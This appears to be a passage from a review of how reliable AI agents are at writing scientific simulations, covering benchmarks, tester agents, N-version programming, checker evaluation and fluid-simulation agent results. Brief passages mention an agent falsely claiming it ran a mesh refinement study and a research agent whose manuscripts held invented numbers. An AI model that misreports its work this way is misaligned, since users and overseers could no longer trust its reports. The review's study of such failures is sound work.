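*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to ordinary software in stages, found that code was only slightly more likely to pass hidden tests when it passed the agent's own tests. Within the same task and stage, the code passed the hidden tests in 52.9% of cases where the agent's own tests were passing at the end of the stage, compared with 47.9% of cases where they were failing.

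The agents also failed to notice earlier errors. In 94.9% of cases where a stage had failed the hidden tests, they did not notice the error afterward. When their own tests passed at the next stage, that stage passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. These figures may not apply to simulation code because, unlike most software, it can be tested against physical laws.

### Giving the tests to a second agent

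Hamdi and colleagues next tried splitting the work between a coder and a tester. Both receive the specification, but each has its own conversation. The coder may run its program up to three times before it must hand over a version. The tester receives this version compiled, without the source code, and writes tests from the specification. It sends back written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. It normally keeps its tests and runs them on every later version, though it can rewrite or remove them. Only the tester can submit the program.

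The team tried Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in both roles, with 85 attempts for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Pass@3 | Pass³ | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 97.6% | 88.8% | 6 of 85 |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 91.8% | 84.7% | 10 of 85 |
| Fable alone, single response | 93.5% | 79.4% | 11 of 85 |
| Astra alone, single response | 93.5% | 68.8% | 15 of 85 |

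The first arrangement had the highest scores in the study. The best single agent with tools reached a Pass³ of 78.8%.

One run on the rubber-like solid shows how a tester can help. Fable's first program passed an analytical check in which the solid deforms uniformly, and its largest displacement error was about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Its feedback led Fable to correct the tangent, the matrix that describes how the forces respond to a small displacement, but four tests still failed after the correction.

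Astra then moved the entire boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but a point inside moved to the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative of a shape function. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and the benchmark's own checks. The test that exposed the last error was a general consistency check, a kind of test that many of the failed agents had relied on too heavily.

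The two agents did much worse on problems that both found hard. Of the 16 wrong programs that the testers approved, 8 were for the Specht shape functions and 7 were for the version of the plate-bending task in which the coder has to write those functions itself. Both models scored perfectly on their Specht tests in the separate test-writing exercise, but there the prompt described each test to write and the faulty programs were prepared in advance. As testers, they had to decide what to test, and the errors came from a real attempt at the task.

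### Why independence can't yet take the credit

Neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra was tested as a single agent that could run its own code, so there is no fair comparison with the pairs. Running and revising code with SimpleAgent raised Opus 5's Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1%. The same gain in points would take Fable from 79.4% to about 91%, higher than either pair scored. Some other models gained nothing, so Fable might not have either. The second agent could therefore account for anything from none of the improvement to all of it.

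The arrangement also changed several things at once by adding a second model, a separate conversation, written feedback, a set of tests that carried over between versions, and a tester that alone could submit. Hamdi and colleagues designed it after studying how agents had failed on the same 17 tasks. They call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing separate agents with a single agent that has the same computing budget.

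In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) isolated some of these factors, though for ordinary software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, and tests for them. A second copy of the model, which couldn't see the first one's conversation, also wrote tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. The researchers tried both sets of tests on programs with 46 seeded faults, over five runs. The first copy's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the second copy's caught 95.4%. When GPT-5.5 replaced the second copy, its tests also caught 85.1%.

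A fresh start therefore seems to help even when the same model writes the tests. The second copy added cases that the first hadn't tested. But Sonnet's programs were correct in every run, so the experiment can't show whether a different model would be better at catching a misreading, which is the main reason to use a different model. GPT-5.5 may also be a weaker tester than Sonnet.

If used unchanged, the extra tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mainly because the researchers' software ran some of the tests incorrectly. With that defect fixed, they would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs.

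### Separately written programs fail together

Long before language models, engineers asked whether programs written by different people contain different mistakes. Some safety systems run several separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote, an approach called N-version programming. Its expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. The students worked separately on the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested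 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One pair shows how far this can go. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. With independent failures, the expected overlap is

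323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3 inputs.

The actual overlap was 323. Version 20 failed every time version 8 did.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference with exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ by only 0.0000015. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that the angle can also be 0. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge, not to an unclear specification. The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes.

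### What shared failures do to a second opinion

Suppose an agent writes two programs for the same problem and accepts the answer if they agree. Each program has a 10% chance of being wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The more often the second program is wrong when the first one is, the fewer errors the comparison catches.

| Second program is wrong when the first is | Both wrong | Programs agree | Accepted answers that are wrong |
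|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent) | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% of the time | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Always | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The first column is the miss rate in the earlier formula for accepted results. If the two programs fail independently, comparing their results cuts the accepted-but-wrong rate from 10% to about 1%. If half of the first program's failures are shared, the rate falls only to 5.6%. Shared failures make the comparison less useful but also make the programs agree more often, so frequent agreement can be falsely reassuring.

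Assuming that the wrong answers are identical is pessimistic. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input in different ways, and comparing their outputs would reveal a problem. Simulations mostly return decimal numbers, and two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same ones. But two programs that both use twice the requested conductivity will agree to many digits, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

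### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

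Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this mistake, and many failed on exactly the same inputs.

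Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131, mainly by removing errors that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting did almost nothing about the common mistake, since the 95th percentile was 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three.

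Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models, most of them older. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share of the possible gain was 24%. Using different models therefore helped somewhat, but changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest and smallest allowed values, where an independent check would be most useful.

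### Nine packages for the same seismic data

These experiments used short programs with a known right answer. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes a comparison of much larger scientific codes. Oil companies find drilling sites by sending sound into the ground and processing the echoes in a long series of mathematical steps. Because the companies compete, they had developed their software separately, often from the same published algorithms.

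Hatton and a colleague, Andy Roberts, compared the results of nine commercial packages, each with about 750,000 lines of code, after each of 14 main steps. All nine processed the same data in the same order, and a 46-page document fixed every setting. The packages agreed to about six significant figures after reading in the data, but to only about one by the end. The disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of the original 1994 report, which Wilson (2021) reproduces in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*

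Geologists need about three significant figures to place a well, and a misplaced well could waste 20 million dollars. A single package gave results that matched to four significant figures on different computers, so differences between computers didn't explain the disagreement. Some results were shifted by one or two samples, a typical sign of a program that starts counting at the wrong place in a list. Each obvious discrepancy that the researchers reported to the developers came from a fault in the software, and correcting the fault removed the discrepancy. Some of these faults had been there for years.

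The comparison therefore exposed errors that the companies' own tests had missed, without anyone knowing the right answer. An agent could use a second program in the same way and investigate when the results disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret. The seismic results fell into distinct groups rather than scattering randomly, and different packages stood out at different steps. Wilson takes this to mean that separate teams made similar mistakes, which fits the Knight and Leveson result. Without a reference, nobody could tell which group, if any, was right. In a later article, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton points out that each correction brought the packages closer together, but nobody could say what they were converging to.

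## How to read developers' own reliability figures

Most users of a simulation agent see a single figure from its developers, such as a 90% success rate, and have to decide how far to trust it. Few can compare nine packages step by step, as Hatton did.

### What a reliability figure must state

The same runs can yield very different reliability figures. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, tested agents that build simulations of factories, where parts queue for machines, workers and vehicles. Two Claude models made 243 attempts at 18 tasks. The researchers set four of the tasks aside in advance and didn't use them while designing the software.

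| What the figure counts | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs (both models, all tasks) | 237 of 243 | 98% |
| Results match a reference (both models, all tasks) | 207 of 243 | 85% |
| Results match a reference (Claude Opus 5.5, 14 main tasks) | 77 of 84 | 92% |
| Results match a reference (Claude Opus 5.5, 4 held-out tasks) | 16 of 24 | 67% |

A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures, so a figure means little without its definition of success. Here, a result counted as a match if production rates and machine use were within 5% of a reference model's, and queue lengths and waiting times were within 15%.

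Taverniers and colleagues report that their complete system succeeded in all 20 attempts at two carbon dioxide storage problems. They counted an attempt as a success if the simulation finished and passed the system's own checks, so a run with an error that the checks missed would count as a success. They acknowledge that they had drawn on both problems when designing the rules they were testing.

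The number of runs can also be misleading. In one of the held-out factory tasks, the request said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts by the two models doubled demand again. This one request, which was arguably at fault itself, accounted for six of Opus's eight failures on held-out tasks. The 24 attempts are therefore better treated as a sample of four tasks, because repeating a task does not test more factory problems.

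A reliability figure also depends on who or what does the scoring. Language models are cheap scorers but can be poor ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five models as judges of whether other agents had completed their tasks, which were general tasks rather than simulations. On one benchmark, when the judges compared a false success with a true one, they rated the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them the full task specification did not improve their results.

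Developers need to report both a checker's miss rate and its false-alarm rate, because a checker can avoid all misses by rejecting every result, or all false alarms by accepting every result.

### A scale of independence

Developers have many chances to make their own figures look better, often without meaning to. The table lists the kinds of test from least to most independent.

| Who chose the cases | Who scored the results | What can still inflate the figure |
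|---|---|---|
| Developers | The agent's own checks | Errors that the checks miss |
| Developers | Developers, using a separate reference | Tuning the system to the cases |
| Developers, who set them aside before finishing the design | Developers, using a separate reference | A choice of familiar or easy problems |
| Outsiders | Developers | Lenient scoring or discarded runs |
| Outsiders | Outsiders, from the raw output | Unrepresentative cases or a faulty reference |

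Raw output means the files the solver wrote, not the agent's report on them. Shende and Camburn's 91% score for physics animations belongs in the first row because it comes from the visual check in their loop. The four held-out factory tasks belong in the third row, and some benchmarks with hidden references belong in the last.

Publication in a journal doesn't make a developer's figure more independent. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* points out that reviewers don't in practice rerun the calculations. People who do look at the runs can reach very different conclusions from the developers. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* cites an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist, Sakana's research agent, which found that 42% of its experiments failed and that its manuscripts contained invented numbers.

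Even a reference model built by experts can be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop for offshore wind foundations. In the three versions that the agent wrote in Python, each foundation took about 5.13 working days, 6% more than the 4.84 in the published model. The researchers traced the difference to an error in the published model, which reserved the wrong crane during one operation. After they corrected the model and the specification, nine new agent-built models agreed with the corrected model to within 0.4%.

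### The Judge Agent

One of the most striking reliability claims for a simulation agent comes from Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*. In this system, a planning agent turns the request into a structured specification, which lists the region, equations, boundary and initial conditions, outputs and tolerance. The Judge Agent then makes five checks before anything runs:

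- The units are consistent.
- The boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible.
- The problem has a unique, stable solution, and the numerical method will converge to it.
- The problem belongs to a recognised class.
- The required resolution is affordable.

If a check fails, the system redesigns the setup up to three times or rejects the problem. In a simulation of burning methane, for instance, the Judge rejected a simple time-stepping method because the reactions run at such different speeds that the method would be unstable. Once a setup passes, another agent writes and runs the solver, and the Judge checks the result for properties such as conservation, symmetry and physical bounds.

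Yang reports that 56 of 134 cases (42%) gave silently wrong answers without the Judge. The five checks reduced this to 8 cases, and the audit reduced it to 2 (1.5%). The exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate, given 2 failures in 134 cases, is about 0.2% to 5.3%. If the true rate were 5.3%, a sample of 134 would contain two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.2%, two or more failures would be about as rare.

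That calculation treats the 134 cases as a random sample of one kind of problem, but they were of three kinds.

| Cases | Number | Silently wrong without the Judge | Wrong with the full Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development problems, used to design the checks | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Tasks from 12 outside scientists | 72 | 34 | 1 |
| Adversarial inputs, written to cause trouble | 50 | 17 (by subtraction) | 2 or 3 |

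Yang designed the checks around the development problems, so results on those problems reveal little about performance on new ones. The overall rate also depends on how many of the test inputs were adversarial. Without the Judge, the system got 34% of the adversarial inputs wrong, compared with 47% of the scientists' ordinary research tasks, so the adversarial inputs seem, surprisingly, to have been easier for it.

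The numbers in the last column don't add up to two. The headline figure includes two adversarial inputs, but the supplement lists three that the audit missed. There was also a wrong answer in the scientists' tasks that persisted after three redesigns, though it wasn't silent if it came with a warning, as it may have. Depending on how these cases are counted, the total ranges from 2 to 4 of 134, and with 4 the interval would extend to about 7.5%.

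**The outside tasks.** These are the best evidence in the paper. The scientists submitted problems that they had already solved in their own research, and judged the answers against their own results. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, no warning | 58 |
| Correct, but flagged by the audit | 6 |
| Rejected because the problem had no well-defined solution | 3 |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
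| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

Yang's success rate of 89% counts the first two rows, 64 of 72 tasks. Consultation resolved five of the six flags, and the sixth remained as a false alarm. The system therefore finished 58 tasks (81%, with an interval of roughly 70 to 89%) without raising a flag. If all six flagged answers were right, the audit's false-alarm rate was 6 in 64, or about 9%. The paper's 1.4% counts only the flag that remained and divides it by all 72 tasks.

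The most useful figure for a user is the share of returned answers that were wrong. On these tasks it was at most 1 in 65 (1.5%), but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Even 8% would be far below the rate without the Judge, when 34 answers in 72 were wrong, so the checks probably help a great deal.

The Judge works from the planning agent's specification, so a mistake in the specification can undermine everything after it. Yang tested this with 20 vague or contradictory requests, and the planning agent wrote incorrect equations for four of them. The Judge caught all four according to the paper's results section, but 75% according to its discussion, which would leave an error in about 5% of such requests. The system probably repaired three by itself and passed the fourth to a person, which would make 75% the repair rate. Even if the Judge caught all four,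 the sample is so small that the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 60%.

The Judge found these errors through inconsistent units or unphysical values. A conductivity of 2 instead of 1 has the right units and a plausible size, so the Judge could miss the rod error.

Every successful answer came with an automatic bound on its error, but Yang notes that the bound holds only if the specification is correct. In a smaller trial, five more scientists each posed a problem, and all five answers came with bounds. One scientist, whose problem was about a packed-bed chemical reactor, judged the answer only partly correct because its mass-transfer coefficients matched the scientist's own only to within 20%. The system had used a standard formula for the coefficients, while the scientist had resolved the flow in detail.

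The comparisons with experts also need care. For medical scans, Yang reports 99% of expert quality, based on image scores of 31.7 and 32.1 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so a ratio of two scores has no clear meaning. The 0.4-decibel gap here means about 10% more mean squared error. For seismic images, "95%" of expert quality is a gap of 1.5 decibels, or about 41% more mean squared error.

It is also unclear which language model produced the results. The methods section names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the supplement names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

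### The two bifurcation failures

The two failures in the headline figure occurred on a buckling problem and a flow near a critical speed. In both, the equations have several solutions and the system returned the wrong one. The audit detected neither error because a wrong solution, such as a column that stays straight when it should buckle, can still pass tests of conservation and symmetry.

Yang proposes three further tests but hasn't tried them. The first would change the load by 5% and flag the result if the solution changes by more than half. This would probably miss the buckling error, because the column can stay straight at both loads. The second would estimate whether small disturbances grow, and the third would rerun the simulation with slightly disturbed conditions. Either could expose the unstable column. Yang says no check that finishes in finite time can catch the remaining failures,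 which seems too pessimistic, at least for buckling.

### Who checked the Judge

Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system, and calls this a significant conflict of interest. As safeguards, a coordinator from outside the company collected all 72 tasks before any of them ran, and Yang fixed the success criteria on December 15, 2025, more than three weeks before the first run. Yang also published the code, tasks and model transcripts. But nobody publicly registered the plan in advance, and the March 2026 version of the paper doesn't name the scientists or the coordinator.

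Three researchers at American universities reran the system on the 12 development problems and got bounded answers to all of them. They received finished specifications, so their runs skipped the step in which a language model interprets the request. The reruns show that the software works on other computers but don't test its miss rate on new problems. No independent group appears to have repeated the 72 outside tasks.

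The development problems are in the second row of the independence scale. The outside tasks are close to the last row, because outsiders both chose and judged them. The 1.5% figure combines both sets with adversarial inputs that Yang chose, so it is less independent than the result for the outside tasks alone.

### How seeded faults measure a checker

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many errors a checker misses. Researchers can find out by planting errors. They start with results known to be correct, introduce one fault into each copy and confirm that it changes the answer by more than the tolerance. They then run the checker on the faulty copies and on some untouched ones. The miss rate is the share of faulty copies that the checker passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched copies that it flags.

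Showing that a checker rarely misses faults takes tests on many different faults. Even if it catches all 72 of 72, the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate is 5%. *CFD Forge* reports 93 decisions about simulations that its system should not accept, and the system accepted none of them. However, some of the decisions were repeats, and the planted faults all came from one family of cases. A controller with fixed rules reached the same verdicts, so the language model added nothing to detection. When the team planted a false error message in a healthy run, every version of the system withheld acceptance.

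Detection rates also depend on where researchers plant the faults. Taverniers and colleagues passed 15 invalid values directly to their physics checks, which caught all of them, but the same checks missed two of the seven faults that the team put into GEOS input files. The checks can catch a fault in an input file only if it affects an output that one of them examines, whereas the direct test gives them the invalid value itself.

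A check can catch a mistake that a tester plants but miss the same mistake when an agent makes it. In the heated rod example, the residual check missed the wrong conductivity because the agent had used it in both the solver and the check. If a tester plants the same value in the solver alone, the check catches it.

Developers who plant faults to test a check tend to choose ones they can think of, and they may have designed the check with the same faults in mind. A high score, like the 14 out of 16 for Somasekharan and colleagues' visual check, may partly reflect faults that were easy to catch.

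Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira measured both kinds of error with the same checker. It ran eight checks that need no reference, such as whether parts disappear and whether a worker counts as busy while their machine is stopped.

| | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Agents' own silent errors | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Seeded faults | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| Correct simulations | 21 of 207 (10%) |

The planted faults look harder to find here than the natural errors, but 15 of the 16 natural errors that the checks flagged were the same mistake, counting a worker on a break as busy. The sixteenth was a simulation in the wrong time unit, which a check flagged for an unrelated reason. The agents made five kinds of silent mistake, and the checks detected only one of them for the right reason. The researchers had also written the checks knowing how the agents failed.

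The checks missed errors such as the doubled demand because those simulations were internally consistent. Comparison with a reference model caught 32 of the 45 planted faults. Some of the other 13 may have changed the results too little to matter, and counting harmless faults as misses makes a checker look worse than it is.

### Faulty validator results among clean ones

A checking agent often relies on other programs, which can also go wrong. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether their agent, DREAMS, would notice when this happened. DREAMS searches for porous crystals that could capture carbon dioxide. Before simulating a crystal, it runs validators, programs that check whether the recorded structure makes chemical sense.

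The team made batches of 200 structure files with results from three validators. In three batches, they gave 20 rejected structures the scores of accepted ones. In six others, they added a false warning about a carbon atom to 6 or 12 valid structures. None of these faults produced an error message. Another 15 batches had no added faults, but some had unusual, genuine results that resembled the faults.

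DREAMS reviewed the results after each validator and reran a sample of files if a count looked abnormal. To be counted as correct, it had to leave clean batches alone and, for faulty ones, either hold back all the altered files or rerun the whole faulty step. Over five runs per batch, it scored a balanced accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a simpler agent with the same tools. A language model without tools missed almost all the faults, and a set of fixed rules triggered validator reruns on many clean batches.

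Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty batches handled correctly and the share of clean ones left alone:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − m) + (1 − f)) / 2,

where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. A score of 0.92 means only that m + f = 0.16. If 40% of results are wrong to begin with, a checker with m = 0.16 and f = 0 leaves an accepted-but-wrong rate of about 10%. One with m = 0 and f = 0.16 leaves none. The two have the same balanced accuracy, so a user needs the separate rates.

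The clean controls make this a better test than one with faults alone, and Chen and colleagues used separate files to finalize the agent's instructions before the final test. But they built every faulty batch so that at least one count fell outside its normal range, and they gave the agent those ranges. A natural fault might affect only two or three files and leave every count normal. The test measures how well the agent investigates a visible anomaly, but it can't measure how often the agent misses faults that leave no visible anomaly.

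### A vendor's comparison

Companies that sell simulation agents also publish comparisons with competitors. JuliaHub's *The Best AI Models Fail at Physics* (2026) compares the company's own Dyad Agent with Claude Code on four physics problems. Both agents used the same language model (Claude Opus 4.8), libraries and documentation. The Dyad Agent passed 11 of 12 trials, and Claude Code passed 7 of 12. The difficulty-weighted scores were 0.899 and 0.533.

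Some parts of the test were well protected. Neither agent could see the reference solutions or influence the grading. A program simulated each submitted model and compared its output with the reference, point by point, using a fixed tolerance.

But JuliaHub chose the problems, the tolerance and the weights. It took the four problems from its own earlier study and left out a fifth. Both agents passed every trial on two of the four. The difference came entirely from the other two, where the Dyad Agent passed five of six trials and Claude Code passed one of six. Judging from the published scores, those two problems carried about 55% of the weight. Equal weights would only narrow the gap from 0.37 to 0.33, but a different choice of problems could have changed the result completely.

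The number of runs is also unclear. JuliaHub describes twelve trials per problem for each agent, or 96 in all, but the results include only three per problem, or 24 in all.

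## Outside tests with hidden references and raw outputs

An outside evaluator can compare a simulation agent's answer with a hidden reference, recompute the agent's reported numbers from the solver's raw output, or trace the claims in the agent's report to the logs. Each check catches mistakes that the others miss.

Suppose three agents simulate the heated rod, whose true peak temperature is 1. The first enters twice the requested conductivity and reports a peak of 0.5. The second runs the simulation correctly but reports the mean, 0.67, as the peak. The third reports the correct peak but falsely claims to have run a mesh refinement study.

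| Outside test | Wrong conductivity | Mean reported as peak | Study never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reference | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Recomputing from raw output | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Tracing claims to the logs | Missed | Possibly missed | Caught |

Recomputing the first agent's peak from its saved temperatures gives 0.5 again, because those temperatures are wrong too. Only the hidden reference exposes that error, but someone has to produce a reference for every task.

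### How CFDLLMBench scores flow agents

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents, MetaOpenFOAM and Foam-Agent, that run OpenFOAM simulations. Both agents look up similar cases, write the input files and run them, and a language model reviewer suggests corrections. The test set, FoamBench, has 110 basic tasks, which vary the boundary conditions or parameter values of 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, and 16 advanced tasks designed by experts in fluid simulation.

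The benchmark records whether each run finishes and how closely its files resemble those of a reference case. It also compares the computed field with the reference at the final time:

error = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²,

where y is a reference value and ŷ is the agent's value at the same point. A run succeeds if it finishes and its error is at most 10%. The resemblance between the files doesn't count, which is sensible because two different setups can both be right.

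The 10% limit allows differences well above 10%, because the formula squares them. If all the agent's values are 30% too low, the error is only 9%. In the rod problem, a conductivity of 1.4 instead of 1 would pass, but a conductivity of 2 would fail with an error of 25%.

Foam-Agent succeeded on 33.6% of the basic tasks and 25% of the advanced ones, and MetaOpenFOAM on 13.6% and 12.5%. On the advanced tasks, this was 4 successes out of 16 against 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the figures don't show what current agents can do.

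The benchmark is not independent of the agent it ranks first. Four of Foam-Agent's five developers also wrote *CFDLLMBench*, including both papers' first authors. They did, however, publish an unflattering result for their own agent. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Foam-Agent's earlier published success rates as 88.2% on the basic tasks and 62.5% on the advanced ones. Those rates count runs that finish, and by that measure *CFDLLMBench* found nearly the same, 83.6% and 62.5%. The drop from 88% to 34% therefore comes mostly from requiring the answer to be accurate.

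MetaOpenFOAM reports tests on only eight tasks, with ten runs of each. A success rate on so few tasks would not be comparable with one on FoamBench, even if both used the same definition of success.

### The same tasks, judged by another team

*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents on the same 126 tasks: Foam-Agent, a newer version of MetaOpenFOAM, ChatCFD, and the paper's own agent, also called EasyFoam. All four used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

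The team scored three things separately. Completion means every required program ran to the end. Numerical soundness covers stability, convergence, mesh quality and physical bounds. The third score covers the quantity the user asked for, such as the drag on a wing, which usually has to lie within a set distance of a hidden reference. A result is acceptable only if it passes all three, and missing evidence counts as a failure.

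For Foam-Agent, the results now come from three papers:

| Source | Finished, of 126 | Accurate or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own rates | 107 (85%) | – |
| *CFDLLMBench* | 102 (81%) | 41 (33%) |
| *EasyFoam* | 75 (60%) | 5 (4%) |

The tests in the last two rows differ because Yin and colleagues used a different language model, a later version of OpenFOAM and stricter criteria. For one cavity flow, their criteria allow the velocity profiles to differ from the reference by at most 8% on average and 20% at any point. Foam-Agent might have done better with the software version and model it used in the earlier test. The table therefore shows how much a success rate depends on the conditions and the definition of success, but not how good Foam-Agent is in general.

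Foam-Agent finished more runs than ChatCFD (75 against 44), but ChatCFD produced more acceptable results (21 against 5). ChatCFD's developers had reported that 82% of runs finished and 68% were faithful to the physics, on 315 cases that were mostly tutorials or variations on them.

### ExtFoamBench

The FoamBench tasks are fairly close to textbook cases, so Yin and colleagues built a harder set, ExtFoamBench. It has 100 tasks in ten families, including air flow around a car, rising bubbles, supersonic jets and stirred tanks. Each family has a baseline and nine variants that change the geometry, physics, solver settings or sequence of runs. One variant requires solving the same problem on three meshes and aligning the results for comparison.

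| | Finished | Numerically sound | Requested quantity correct | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FoamBench (126)** | | | | |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
| **ExtFoamBench (100)** | | | | |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
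| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |

On ExtFoamBench, 56 of EasyFoam's 62 numerically sound runs failed on the requested quantity. In 51 of those 56, the agent had extracted the quantity, but at least one comparison with the reference failed. All 56 runs would have passed checks for stability and convergence.

EasyFoam leads a benchmark that its own developers designed, just as Foam-Agent did in *CFDLLMBench*. But its lead doesn't depend on the exact tolerances. When the developers doubled every tolerance, EasyFoam's acceptable results on ExtFoamBench rose from six to nine, and the other three agents still had none.

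To test the evaluator, the team took one task from each family and ran the reference case, an exact repeat, a version with a stricter solver tolerance, and a version with the wrong physics. The evaluator accepted all 30 correct runs and rejected all ten wrong ones. The errors were large, such as reversed gravity, half the jet speed or ten times the viscosity. With only ten wrong runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 30%. The correct runs were all near-copies of the reference. None used a different but equally good mesh, which could move a result outside the evaluator's tolerance, so the evaluator may reject more correct work than this test suggests.

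### What repair adds

Both papers also report results with parts of the loop switched off, which show what repair contributes. In the table, "right" means accurate for Foam-Agent and acceptable on all three scores for EasyFoam.

| | Tasks | Finished and right | Finished but wrong | Wrong, as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam-Agent without reviewer | 110 | 22 | 19 | 46% |
| Foam-Agent with reviewer | 110 | 37 | 55 | 60% |
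| EasyFoam without repair | 63 | 31 | 20 | 39% |
| EasyFoam with repair | 63 | 35 | 28 | 44% |

Repair produced more correct results in both systems, but it added more finished runs with wrong results than with correct ones. Foam-Agent's reviewer added 51 finished runs, only about 15 of them accurate. As expected from the earlier arithmetic on repair, a user who trusts every finished run is worse off with the repaired results. The EasyFoam difference is small enough to be chance, since each row comes from separate runs.

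Written guidance on fluid simulation helped EasyFoam more than repair did. Removing repair lowered the number of acceptable results from 35 to 31, and removing the guidance as well lowered it to 23.

Repair works best when a check identifies the specific cause. In one task the user asked for 500 solver iterations, but the agent had copied a tutorial whose settings stop the solver once it converges, so the run ended normally after 145. EasyFoam detected the conflict but did not fix it when run without repair. With repair, it deleted the stopping rule and reran the case, which then passed every test.

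### Recomputing the reported numbers

A number in an agent's report is hard to check if nobody can tell which run it came from. Qu and colleagues built UrbanWind-AgentBench to test for this problem in simulations of wind around buildings, which city planners study to predict street-level comfort and the spread of pollution. The team made references for 30 of the benchmark's 200 tasks, all using OpenFOAM, and tested agents on those 30.

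Each task comes with a contract that lists what may vary, what must stay fixed, the numerical limits and the files to hand in. One task compares three values of ground roughness, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 metres, while keeping the wind speed, wind direction, mesh and turbulence model the same. If an agent also changes the wind speed in one of the three runs, each simulation may be sound on its own, but the comparison no longer measures the effect of roughness.

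A task is worth 100 points, in two parts:

| Part | What earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | All required files present | 15 |
| | Files readable by a program | 10 |
| | Commands, logs and results match up | 15 |
| | Raw solver output included | 10 |
| | Reported numbers point to raw files | 5 |
| | Conclusions, with evidence and limits | 5 |
| Numerical | Recomputation and comparison with the reference; varies by task | 40 |

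For one inflow task, the numerical part gives 12 points for suitable raw data, 8 for reported arrays that match that data, 5 for a main result that can be recomputed, and 15 for agreement with the reference. The scoring program and references reach the agent's computer only after the agent has stopped.
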